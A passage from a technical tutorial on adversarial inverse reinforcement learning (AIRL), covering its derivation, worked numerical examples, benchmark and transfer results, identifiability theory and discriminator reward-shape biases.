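This assumes that f is flexible enough to take these values, and it applies only to states and actions that occur in the data. If the expert is also optimal under entropy regularisation with a temperature of 1, the soft-policy formula gives log π_E = Q − V, so f is the expert's advantage.

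Kang stresses that this gives us no more information than the expert's action probabilities, which the classifier in the previous section estimated without an adversary. AIRL adds a policy trained in the environment and the option of restricting the form of f, for example by splitting it into a reward and a shaping term.

### One update in numbers

Suppose the expert and the policy visit a state equally often and choose among three actions there. The table shows the best discriminator for the policy's current behaviour.

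| Action | Expert's probability | Policy's probability | D | Policy's reward, f − log π | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | −1.61 | −2.30 |

For action A, D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the odds are 2 to 1. These odds equal exp(f)/0.25, so exp(f) = 0.5 and f = ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The policy's reward is the log of the odds, ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The policy therefore learns to take A and B more often and C less often.

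When the policy's probability for A reaches 0.5, D falls to ½ and the reward becomes ln 1 = 0. But f is still ln 0.5, because the change in the policy affects only the π(a|s) term in the formula. A new policy trained from scratch on f, with the same entropy bonus, would choose the three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, uses a neural network that outputs D directly, without this structure. At the optimum, the discriminator's log-odds are the log of the ratio of the expert's frequency to the policy's. In our example these would be the numbers in the reward column, and they all become 0 once the policy matches the expert. If a new policy were then trained on this saved discriminator, every behaviour would get the same score.

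Saving the discriminator before training finishes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that when it is saved, the policy takes the three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. GAIL's log-odds are then −0.18, 0.29 and 0. The action the expert takes most often ranks last, because this policy takes it even more often than the expert does. The log-odds are useful for correcting this policy but misleading for any other.

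Adding log π back to GAIL's log-odds recovers f, but at the optimum this is log π_E, which the final policy already gives us. Kang also rules out fitting a Q-function to GAIL's final policy and deriving a reward from it. Matching the expert's frequencies constrains the Q-function's errors only on average, so large errors of opposite sign can cancel.

### Running the algorithm

Fu and colleagues alternate between the two networks as follows:

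1. Collect expert trajectories, and initialise the policy and the discriminator.
2. Run the current policy to collect new trajectories.
3. Train the discriminator by logistic regression to separate expert steps from policy steps.
4. Set the reward for each step to log D − log(1 − D).
5. Improve the policy on this reward with any policy optimisation method, and return to step 2.

The paper's background section, which describes GAN-GCL, gives the trajectory reward as log(1 − D) − log D, the opposite sign to the one in its algorithm and appendix. In our example, this version would give action A a reward of −ln 2 and drive the policy away from the expert. The appendix also contains an expression labelled as the gradient of the discriminator's loss that is actually the gradient of the negative loss. Anyone implementing the method should follow the algorithm.

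The expert has to be somewhat random, as stated in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, from the documentation of the open-source library imitation. This is because f has to reach log π_E, which is minus infinity for an action the expert never takes. For such an action f keeps falling, much as the route weight kept growing for a driver who always took the first route. Recordings of people usually contain some variation, but recordings of a finished program that always picks its top action may contain none.

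AIRL also needs the policy's probability for every action in the training data, including the expert's actions, because π(a|s) is part of the discriminator. A policy that only outputs a chosen action therefore doesn't work, and the `imitation` library raises an error if given one. GAIL's discriminator doesn't need these probabilities.

Fu and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task in their imitation experiments. The library's example uses at least 60 episodes for a very simple task, balancing a pole on a cart. Each discriminator batch contains equal numbers of expert and policy steps, as the derivation requires. The example makes 16 discriminator updates per round of policy training, while the default is 2. The reward still reflects an older policy if there are too few updates, but too many can make the discriminator memorise the current batch and become overconfident, much as it does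 with whole trajectories.

The discriminator is also trained mostly on the latest policy's behaviour. As training goes on, the reward may stop penalising mistakes that only earlier policies made, and a new policy trained from scratch would then repeat them. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues included samples from the previous 20 iterations among the negatives. This departs from the derivation, which assumes that the negatives come from the policy whose probabilities appear in D, but it seems a reasonable compromise when the reward has to work for a new policy.

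The library's example also normalises the reward network's inputs with running statistics. Without this, a feature measured in large units can dominate the discriminator early in training, even if it has little to do with the task. By default, the library raises an error if training episodes differ in length, because where an episode ends can leak information about the reward.

Fu and colleagues trained the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. The library's example uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a later method with the same aim. Small updates suit AIRL because the discriminator's scores are reliable only near behaviour it was trained on. The choice of optimiser can affect whether the learned reward transfers to a new environment. Fu and colleagues weighted the entropy term by 0.1 on their locomotion tasks,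 although the derivation uses a weight of 1. They chose the hyperparameters by grid search, which requires a score for comparing settings, and a real application has no true reward to provide that score.

AIRL needs a lot of interaction with the environment. According to a comment in the library's example, matching the expert takes 2 million steps, even for balancing a pole on a cart. Kang notes that the discriminator needs fresh samples from the current policy, so AIRL cannot learn from a fixed set of recordings alone. Because the updates alternate, as in generative adversarial networks, training may also fail to converge or may settle on a poor solution.

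A second implementation, described in econirl's *AIRL*, replaces the policy optimiser with exact planning for small problems with finite sets of states and actions. After each round of discriminator updates, it uses known transition probabilities to solve for the soft value function, then computes the policy from it. The package's own test has 16 states, 4 actions and 24,000 recorded steps, and it meets the conditions under which AIRL should recover the reward. After 150 rounds, the learned policy's action probabilities were within a total variation distance of 0.006 of the true policy's, but the reward still had a normalised error of about 0.10.

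### The original imitation benchmark

Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAIL and GAN-GCL on four simulated control tasks. In three, the policy moves a body with several joints (Ant, Swimmer and Half-Cheetah), and in the fourth it swings up a pendulum. They trained the expert policies with TRPO on the true reward, which they did not give to the three algorithms. The table gives mean scores over five runs, measured with the true reward.

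| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

(Some copies of the paper drop the minus sign from the random policy's Half-Cheetah score, which would make random behaviour look better than state-only AIRL. The figure of −988.4 is from a copy in which Fu and colleagues print the sign.)

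AIRL closed 82% of the gap between the random policy and the expert on Ant, and at least 95% on the other three tasks. GAIL closed between 89% and 99% across the four tasks. AIRL did better on Pendulum and Half-Cheetah, while GAIL did better on Ant and very slightly better on Swimmer. Fu and colleagues fairly call the difference negligible, although they don't report how much the five runs varied. GAN-GCL did reasonably well only on Pendulum. On Swimmer it did no better than the random policy, given the same number of samples as the other methods.

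At the time, this was evidence against a common belief that learning a reward is an indirect and inefficient way to imitate someone. But the test is only weak evidence of the reward's quality. The scores come from policies trained alongside the discriminator in the expert's own environment, a setup that Fu and colleagues compare to testing on the training set. A policy can reach the expert's score with help from a long series of changing rewards, even if the last of them would be useless for training a new policy from scratch.

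The state-only version of AIRL makes the reward depend only on the state, which matters for transfer to new environments. It scored almost as high as the unrestricted version on Pendulum and Swimmer, but less than half as high on Half-Cheetah.

### Training a new policy on the finished reward

Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, trained AIRL, froze the reward, and used it to train a new policy from scratch, a test missing from the original benchmark. They used the unrestricted version of AIRL, in which f can depend on both state and action.

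One of their tasks was MountainCar, where a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to build momentum. The expert thrusts left in some situations and right in others. AIRL's learned reward strongly favoured thrusting right, and coasting never had the highest reward. A new policy trained on this reward never learned to rock the car. Yet Silue and colleagues say that AIRL's own policy eventually becomes effective on the standard benchmarks, which include MountainCar. A good policy at the end of AIRL training is therefore weak evidence that the reward is good.

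Their harder test was two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players see only part of the state and learn the payoff at the end of each hand. The demonstrations came from over a million recorded decisions by strong amateurs and professionals. The researchers used a standard method, deep Q-learning (DQN), to train one player on AIRL's reward and another on the actual winnings, then had them play each other. The player trained on AIRL's reward lost an average of 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, with a standard error of 34. Professionals regard 50 thousandths as a sizeable margin, and someone who folded every hand would lose about 750, assuming the small blind is half the big one.

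The recordings have no folds, because players who fold never reveal their cards. Knowing when to fold is a large part of poker, so this makes the game an awkward test. But the missing folds can't fully explain the result, because Silue and colleagues' modified method, Hybrid-AIRL, learned from the same recordings and won 96 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 14.

Hybrid-AIRL makes three changes. The first adds behaviour cloning to the policy's objective:

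policy loss = (1 − α)(−f + log π) + α × (cloning loss).

The cloning loss penalises the policy for giving low probability to the expert's actions. It isn't part of the reward, but it affects what the discriminator learns. A policy that quickly becomes competent supplies negative examples that resemble the expert's behaviour, so the discriminator has to learn finer differences than an untrained policy's obvious mistakes. On MountainCar, a weight of about α = 0.1 was enough. At α = 1, the discriminator has no effect on the policy, and performance was worse. The α that gave the best policy during joint training did not always give the best reward.

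Once the policy is competent, the discriminator soon receives almost nothing but good behaviour and can start fitting noise. The second change adds random noise to the policy's actions before the discriminator receives them. Within each batch, the noise ranges from strong to weak, so some negatives are always clearly worse than the expert. On MountainCar, keeping a little noise even in the cleanest samples usually worked better. The altered actions no longer follow the probabilities π(a|s) in the formula for D, so the result f = log π_E doesn't strictly apply.

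The third change penalises the squared difference between f and the true reward on the demonstrated steps, when that reward is available. A moderate weight of about 0.25 improved the learned reward on MountainCar. The penalty is odd in inverse reinforcement learning, which is usually used to find a reward that nobody has. It also moves f toward the true reward, while training the discriminator moves f toward the expert's advantage, which is generally a different function. The poker player didn't use this penalty, so its result is better evidence for the method than the MountainCar curves.

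Silue and colleagues compared Hybrid-AIRL only with plain AIRL and left comparisons with other recent methods to future work. The poker opponent was a standard DQN player, a modest baseline. They didn't include a player trained purely by cloning, so we can't tell how much the learned reward contributed beyond imitation. They also point out that the reward isn't guaranteed to work under different dynamics.

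## Recovering a reward that survives a change of environment

Many rewards fit the same data, and which one the method returns determines whether the learned reward still works after the arm, the table or the road network changes.

### Shaping and swapped actions

Potential-based shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

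r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, moving from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 5 adds 3 to the reward, and moving back subtracts 3. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving −Φ(s₀) plus a term for the final state, which is zero if we set the potential to zero where episodes end. Since −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, shaping cannot change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to a reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the dynamics are unknown.

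Engineers often add shaping on purpose because hints speed up learning. A shaping bonus adds reward when the gripper approaches the mug and takes it back when the gripper leaves, so hovering gains no extra reward, as it did with the per-step bonus in the first section.

Reward learning can also produce unintended shaping, which causes problems. Suppose that from the start state, action L leads to a goal and action R leads to another state. Leaving the goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and there is no discounting. We shape this reward with a potential of 5 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and store the result in a table with one entry per state and action. The entry for taking L from the start is 5, and the entry for leaving the goal is 1 − 5 = −4. All other entries are 0.

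| | Total true reward | Total from the shaped table |
|---|---|---|
| L, in training | 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| R, in training | 0 | 0 |
| L, after the actions swap effects | 0 | 5 |
| R, after the actions swap effects | 1 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

In training, the table gives both actions the correct totals. If the two actions then swap effects, R is the right choice, but the table scores L higher by 9.

The error arises because the table records the 5 as a bonus for taking L, when it was a bonus for arriving at the goal. If we had kept the bonus as a function of the next state, the reward for R would now be 5 for arriving and −4 for leaving, which gives the correct total of 1.

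Fu and colleagues use a version of this example that repeats forever. The policy goes from a central state to either A or B and back, receiving a reward of 1 for each return from A and −1 for each return from B. A shaped table gives these rewards on the way out instead. When the actions swap effects, a policy trained on the table goes to B every time, so its true reward is −1 per trip, although the table gives it 1.

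### Why the plain AIRL reward copies the expert

The unrestricted form of AIRL runs into this problem in an extreme form. As the previous section showed, its f converges to the log of the expert's policy, which for a soft-optimal expert is the advantage:

f(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

This is the true reward shaped with the expert's own value function as the potential, and stored by state and action.

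In the example, the soft value of the start is ln(e + 1) ≈ 1.31, so f is 1 − 1.31 = −0.31 for L and 0 − 1.31 = −1.31 for R. The goal and the other state each allow only one action, so f is 0 there. A new policy trained on f with the same entropy bonus takes L with probability 0.73, as the expert did. This probability stays the same after the swap because the calculation doesn't depend on where L leads.

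If the reward f is log π_E(a|s), then exp f sums to 1 over the actions in each state. The soft value is therefore zero everywhere, under any dynamics, and the optimal policy is π_E. In theory, then, retraining in a new environment on the reward that unrestricted AIRL converges to just reproduces the expert's old policy. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics. They call a reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in that set.

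### Giving the shaping a place of its own

AIRL's remedy is to build f from two functions, which can both be neural networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The discriminator is otherwise unchanged. The term g can depend only on the current state, so any information about where an action leads has to enter through h, which has the form of a potential. After training, we keep g as the reward.

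In the example, f is 1 higher for L than for R. Since g(start) and h(start) are the same for both actions, h must be 1 higher at the goal than at the other state. The goal and the other state both lead to the same end state, and f is 0 on both of those steps, so g must also be 1 higher at the goal. After the swap, R correctly gets 1 more reward than L under g.

Fu and colleagues prove more generally that if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and satisfy a decomposability condition, and f reaches its optimum, then g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the expert's value function plus a constant.

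A chessboard can illustrate decomposability. Suppose a piece must move to a neighbouring square at every step, so it alternates between black and white squares. Adding 1 to the reward of every black square doesn't change the expert's behaviour, because every path from a given square visits black squares at the same times. We therefore cannot tell from the recordings whether black squares carry that extra reward. This matters in a new environment where the piece can stay put, because a policy trained on the wrong reward may keep it on a black square forever.

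Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. On the chessboard, each square is linked to the squares of its own color and to no others. Decomposability requires every state to be linked to every other. Allowing the piece to stay put on even one square satisfies this requirement, because the expert can then choose between a black square and a white one, and its choices reveal how the two compare.

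The proof starts with two rewards, r and r′, that both depend only on the state and both explain the expert's policy. Their Q-functions can differ only by some function of the state, u(s), and putting this into the equation for Q gives

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[u(s′)] − u(s).

Neither reward depends on the action, so E[u(s′)] doesn't either. If the dynamics are deterministic, u must therefore have the same value at every state reachable from s in one step. A chain of links connects all the states, so u is constant, and r′ is r plus a constant. This is the first of the paper's two theorems on disentangled rewards. Under decomposability, a state-only reward that explains the expert is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

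The other theorem is the converse claim that a reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state. This holds for rewards of the form r(s, a). In an environment where actions have no effect, all actions are equally good under a true reward that depends only on the state, but a learned reward that depends on the action will favour some of them. Fu and colleagues state the theorem for rewards that can also depend on the next state s′, and that version is too strong. Potential-based shaping is a counterexample, since it depends on s′ and leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics.

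So in theory we could also keep the whole of f, provided we evaluate it at the next state the policy reaches in the new environment. But h contains hints from the old environment. If a wall has moved, those hints lead toward a passage that is now blocked, and a policy that explores little may never learn to go another way.

### What the guarantee assumes

Requiring the true reward to depend only on the state excludes many rewards, including penalties for force, energy use or jerky movement, which depend on the action. If the expert pushes the mug gently to avoid wearing out a motor, g cannot represent that. Training may instead lower the reward of states where hard pushes tend to happen, which looks reasonable in the old environment but is wrong in the new one.

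When an action's outcome is random, the restricted discriminator may be unable to reach the optimum that the proof assumes. Suppose an action leads to the goal half the time and to another state otherwise. At that optimum, f equals log π_E(a|s), which is a single number for that action, but g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) takes a different value for each outcome unless h is equal at both. Fu and colleagues describe f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

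Convergence is also a strong assumption. In the econirl test described earlier, the reward was still noticeably wrong when the policy was almost perfect. Even the optimum fixes g only at states that appear in the data. A change of environment tends to send the policy to other states, so transfer depends on how g extrapolates. In their continuous control tasks, Fu and colleagues made g a linear function and used a two-layer network only for h. A linear g is less likely to take strange values at states outside the data, though it can represent fewer rewards.

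The leftover constant is harmless only when the policy cannot change how long an episode lasts. If reaching the goal ends the episode, adding 0.1 to the reward in every state increases the return from delaying.

### The transfer tests of 2018

Fu and colleagues began with random problems that had 16 states and 4 actions. The policy always started in state 1, and it received a reward of 1 for taking any action in state 0 and no reward elsewhere. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the version whose reward could also depend on actions recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The state-only reward gave optimal performance, while the state-action reward did only slightly better than acting at random, as we would expect if it reproduces the old policy when the same actions now lead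 to unrelated states.

The second test was a small maze in which a point has to get around a wall to a goal. The way around was on the left during training and on the right at test time. For the third test, the researchers trained on a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. In both tests, the algorithms learned a reward in the original environment, and the researchers then used TRPO to train a new policy on that reward in the changed one. GAIL has no reusable reward, so they instead moved its finished policy to the changed environment without further training. The table gives mean scores over five runs, from the complete copy of Fu and colleagues' paper.

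| Method | Reward depends on | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy moved across | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL scored within 0.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. The state-action version kept pushing the point toward the blocked passage and scored about the same as GAIL's old policy. The comparison between the two AIRL versions is the most informative in the table because both had the same demonstrations and a new policy trained in the new maze, so retraining alone doesn't explain the difference.

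The ant result is more mixed. The score of 130.3 closes about half the gap between GAIL's policy and training on the true reward. Still, the disabled ant learned a gait that appears in none of the demonstrations. The original ant runs sideways, whereas the disabled one turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. A reward that only described the old gait is unlikely to have produced this. But the learned reward was either missing something or harder to optimise than the true one, and we can't tell which from the scores.

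GAN-GCL failed with both kinds of reward, so restricting the reward to the state doesn't help if the algorithm can't learn a good reward. The paper doesn't report the spread across the five runs and tests only one changed environment for each continuous task, so the results are weak evidence for a claim about dynamics in general.

### Disappointing replications and the choice of optimiser

Later researchers had less success. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) summarise the criticisms in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Three papers from 2020 and 2022 found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, even with TRPO replaced by soft actor-critic (SAC), a more efficient optimiser that reuses experience from earlier policies and adds an entropy bonus. Others objected that decomposability is too idealised, or that the proof doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium it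 describes.

Plain imitation also drew complaints, including that the discriminator overfits. For this, Zhang and colleagues cite, among others, a paper by Sestini and colleagues on procedurally generated environments, where a program creates a new layout for each level. Such levels seem ideal for testing transfer, but they complicate training. If the expert's demonstrations cover a few dozen levels while the policy plays new ones, the discriminator can identify the expert's data by the layout alone. Restricting the policy to the demonstrated levels removes this clue, but the learned reward must then transfer to all the others.

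Zhang and colleagues reply that the poor transfer comes from using an optimiser that doesn't suit the stage of training. They recommend SAC for imitation, with several policy updates for each discriminator update to limit overfitting. For transfer, they recommend learning the reward with PPO, which trains only on data from the latest policy, and then using SAC to train a new policy on that reward.

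They tested this on five changes of environment. Two repeat the 2018 tests, which moved the maze's opening to the other side and disabled the ant's front legs. Two more learn the reward in one of two simpler mazes and test it in a maze with several walls. The last doubles the length of the ant's legs. PPO and SAC each learned a reward, and each then trained a new policy on both rewards. Rewards learned with SAC did badly with either optimiser. Rewards learned with PPO did well with either optimiser on the original maze change, but on the other four changes they did clearly better when SAC trained the new policy. In all five, learning the reward with PPO and the new policy with SAC came close to SAC trained on the true reward. The result also held for rewards saved at six different points late in training, so it doesn't depend on a lucky stopping point.

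This is good evidence for the recipe. The explanation for it is less convincing. In their proof, Zhang and colleagues suppose that SAC-based AIRL has learned a state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy, and find that it must be

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[u(s′)] − u(s) + γαE[log π*(a′|s′)],

where α is the weight of the entropy bonus and π* is the expert's policy. The last term depends on the old policy, and so on the old dynamics. But it appears only because the proof gives the learner an entropy bonus and the expert none. When both have the same bonus, as in the original proof of Fu and colleagues, the term cancels. Fu and colleagues also used an entropy bonus with TRPO in their own transfer tests, at full weight in the maze, where the reward transferred almost perfectly.

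Two of the same researchers offered a different explanation later that year. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) attribute the problem to SAC's use of old data. An algorithm that learns about policy π from the actions of an earlier policy π_b has to reweight each sample by π(a|s)/π_b(a|s). These weights vary more as the two policies diverge, which makes the updates noisier, and the noise can affect the learned reward. This fits the success of TRPO and PPO, which both use fresh data. However, standard SAC implementations don't use these weights, because they draw new actions from the current policy when updating the Q-function, so the argument applies better to related algorithms that do use them than to the SAC in the experiments.

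Testing an optimiser that reuses old data but has no entropy bonus could distinguish between the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, in their first paper, but its gradients vanished during imitation. So PPO seems safer for learning a reward that has to transfer, though the reasons remain unclear.

### When one environment is enough

The dispute about decomposability is easier to settle with an exact description of the rewards that fit one policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, provide it for problems without a time limit. Take a policy π that gives every action some probability, and choose any function v(s) at all. Exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal with v as its value function:

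r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

This has the same form as the time-dependent formula in the first section. To see why it holds, let V be the real soft value under this reward, and let d = V − v. Substituting into the formula for the soft value gives

exp d(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γE[d(s′)]).

At the state where d is largest, the right-hand side is at most exp(γ max d). So max d ≤ γ max d, which is impossible if max d is positive. The same reasoning at the state where d is smallest shows that d is never negative, so d is zero everywhere. Since this works for every v, the expert's policy carries no information about the value function. We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the expert prefers an action for its immediate reward or for what comes later.

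Choosing v = 0 gives r = log π, the reward that copies the expert. Cao and colleagues point out that methods that assume action probabilities proportional to exp r tacitly assume an expert for whom the future makes no difference.

Suppose we know that the reward depends only on the state. Then log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] must be the same for every action in a given state. With ten states and four actions, that gives 30 equations for the ten unknown values of v. Two solutions can differ only by a function u whose expected value at the next state doesn't depend on the action. So a single environment determines a state-only reward, up to a constant, exactly when the only such functions are constants.

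Decomposability guarantees this when each action has a certain outcome, but the guarantee can fail badly when outcomes are random. For example, if every action leads to a state chosen uniformly at random, all the states are linked and decomposability holds, but the expert's choice of action has no effect. A soft-optimal expert therefore acts at random under every state-only reward, and we can't learn from the recordings which reward is true. The original proof misses this case because it requires u to be equal at all possible next states, while the equation requires only the average of u over next states to be equal across actions.

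Zhang and colleagues replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix P, whose entries give the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy. With |S| states, they require the rank of P − I to be |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix. This means that the expert, whatever state it starts in, must eventually settle into the same group of states and stay there. Their example has three states, two of which are impossible to leave. From the middle state, the expert moves to each of the three, including the middle one itself, with probability 1/3. All three states are linked, but the rank is 1, not the required 2.

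By the exact test above, this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient, although the same group's second paper claims it is both. It is not sufficient because the environment with random outcomes has the required rank but reveals nothing about the reward. The three-state example shows that it is not necessary. Suppose that three actions lead with certainty from the middle state, each to a different one of the three states. An expert who takes them equally often shows that the three states have equal value, which determines the reward up to a constant, even though the rank is too low. The matrix P averages over the expert's actions, which discards the comparisons between actions that make the reward identifiable.

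This limits what we can conclude from the random-matrix analysis in the same paper. Nobody knows the transition matrix of a complicated environment, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as random, drawing each row uniformly from all possible probability distributions. They prove that as the number of states grows, P − I has one singular value of exactly zero, and all the others approach 1. If the others were close to zero, small errors in the data could become large errors in the solution. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states were consistent with this. They conclude that the environment almost always permits transfer, and that failures come from the optimiser.

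But a matrix drawn this way lets the policy jump from any state to any other in a single step, which isn't possible for a robot or in a maze. In a corridor of 100 squares where each step goes left or right with equal probability, or stays put when a wall is in the way, the smallest nonzero singular value of P − I is about 0.0005, far from 1. When Zhang and colleagues added barriers that rule out some moves, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers got wider. In most real environments, they are much further from 1 than in those experiments.

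### Learning from a second environment or a different horizon

When we can't assume that the reward depends only on the state, we need more information to find it, such as demonstrations from a second expert who has the same reward but faces different dynamics or has a different discount factor. Suppose action A gives an unknown reward a and ends the episode, while action B gives b and leads to a state that gives c one step later. The log-odds of choosing A are a − b − γc. An expert with γ = 0.9 chooses A 33% of the time, so the log-odds are −0.7, which many values of a, b and c fit. Now suppose a less patient expert with γ = 0.5 chooses A 62% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.5. The difference between the two log-odds is 1.2, and it equals 0.4c, so c is 3 and a − b is 2.

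Cao and colleagues prove the general result. Subtracting the formulas for the two experts removes the reward and leaves linear equations in their two value functions. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 equations and 20 unknowns. If the two settings differ enough for these equations to have essentially one solution, either the experts' behaviour determines a single reward up to a constant, or no reward explains both experts' behaviour. Finding that no reward fits is also useful, because it means that the experts want different things or that the model of their behaviour is wrong.

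The closer the two discount factors are, the more an error in the difference between the log-odds changes c. In the example, an error of 0.1 changes c by 0.25. If the discount factors were 0.90 and 0.89, the same error would change c by 10. Estimates of policies and dynamics always contain some error, so Cao and colleagues advise checking how sensitive the equations are to it.

Kareem Amin and colleagues showed that observing an expert in several well-chosen environments identifies a state-only reward up to scale and a constant, without entropy regularisation. No method can do better in this setting, because doubling the reward of a perfectly optimal expert does not change its behaviour. According to Zhang and colleagues, Rolland and colleagues extended the results of Cao and colleagues to multiple experts.

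Cao and colleagues, building on earlier work by Kim and colleagues, show that a single soft-optimal expert can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the task has a deadline and the reward stays the same over time. The expert considers a shorter future with two steps left than with twenty, and the difference between its choices at those times separates immediate reward from later value. We must also know the reward at the final step, and the expert's actions must be able to produce sufficiently varied patterns of state visits.

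For deterministic dynamics, this works if the expert can stay put in the starting state and reach every other state within d steps, and the deadline is at least d + 1 steps away. The chessboard again fails these conditions, because every move changes colour, which hides the difference between the colours however late the deadline is. Since the expert's policy now changes with the time remaining, estimating it takes many recordings of complete episodes, whereas one long recording is enough for an expert without a deadline.

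When a second expert or a deadline isn't available, we can instead make assumptions about the structure of the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* considers rewards that may vary over time and uses two assumptions. The first is that the reward rarely changes, so the method looks for the compatible reward with the fewest changes. The second is that a small number of features can express the reward, so the method looks for a matrix of the lowest possible rank. Both assumptions narrow the set of candidates without new recordings, but we can't check them against the recordings we have, because every candidate explains those equally well. If the expert's real reward changes often or needs many features, the search still returns a simple one, and we would find the mistake only after changing the environment.

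## How the AIRL discriminator learns the wrong thing

The identification results above assume an optimal discriminator. In practice, the discriminator can use any difference it finds between the expert's data and the policy's, and the policy is trained only to raise the resulting score. Most experiments on the resulting failures use GAIL, whose discriminator is also trained to separate expert data from policy data but lacks AIRL's special form.

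### Rewards that pay for time

Adversarial methods turn the discriminator's output D into a reward in several ways. GAIL commonly uses −log(1 − D), which is never negative, though a variant uses log D, which is never positive. AIRL uses the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign. At D = ½, where training ideally ends, the three rewards are 0.69, −0.69 and 0 per step.

Suppose that pushing the mug onto the coaster takes 10 steps and ends the episode. With D = ½ everywhere and no discounting, the reward −log(1 − D) totals 6.9 for finishing and 693 for circling the mug for 1,000 steps. With the reward log D, the totals are −6.9 and −693, so the policy gains by ending the episode as fast as it can, even by knocking the mug to the floor if that also ends it.

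A trained discriminator would give the circling steps low scores, but circling may still earn more in total. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the policy goes back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. The backward step never appears in the demonstrations, so it earns 0. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of both datasets, so D = ½ and it earns 0.69 each time. The final step makes up half of the expert's data but a quarter of the policy's, so D = ⅔ and it earns 1.10. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44. (The paper prints rewards of 0.3 and 0.477 because it uses base-10 logarithms, which doesn't change the conclusion.) The direct route earns more only if γ is below about 0.73.

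This bias can look like successful learning. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5 and trained a policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The policy had no demonstrations and no learned reward, yet it scored around 1,000. That was about a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning achieved.

AIRL's log-odds reward can cause the opposite problem by encouraging the policy to end episodes early. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's clumsy behaviour. If D = 0.1, each step gives a reward of −2.2, while everything after the episode ends counts as zero, so the policy can get a higher return by falling over at once. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared reward formulas using a GAIL discriminator. The table gives normalised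 returns, where successful imitation scores about 1.

| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| log D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Log-odds | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

In the first four tasks, the episode ends early if the robot falls. In the last two, it has a fixed length, and all three formulas work. Wang concludes that −log(1 − D) suits typical control tasks, but it has an advantage in these tasks because, wherever episode length can vary, success mostly depends on staying upright. A positive reward isn't enough by itself, since exp(D), which is always at least 1, scored about zero on Ant, perhaps because it gives such a high reward to behaviour that looks nothing like the expert's.

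The correction in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* is to learn a reward for having finished. When an episode reaches a terminal state, Kostrikov and colleagues add an absorbing state, which the policy can never leave. An extra indicator is 1 in this state and all the other inputs are 0. They add it to the demonstrations too, so the discriminator learns a score for it. The return from the last real step is then

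R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_abs)/(1 − γ),

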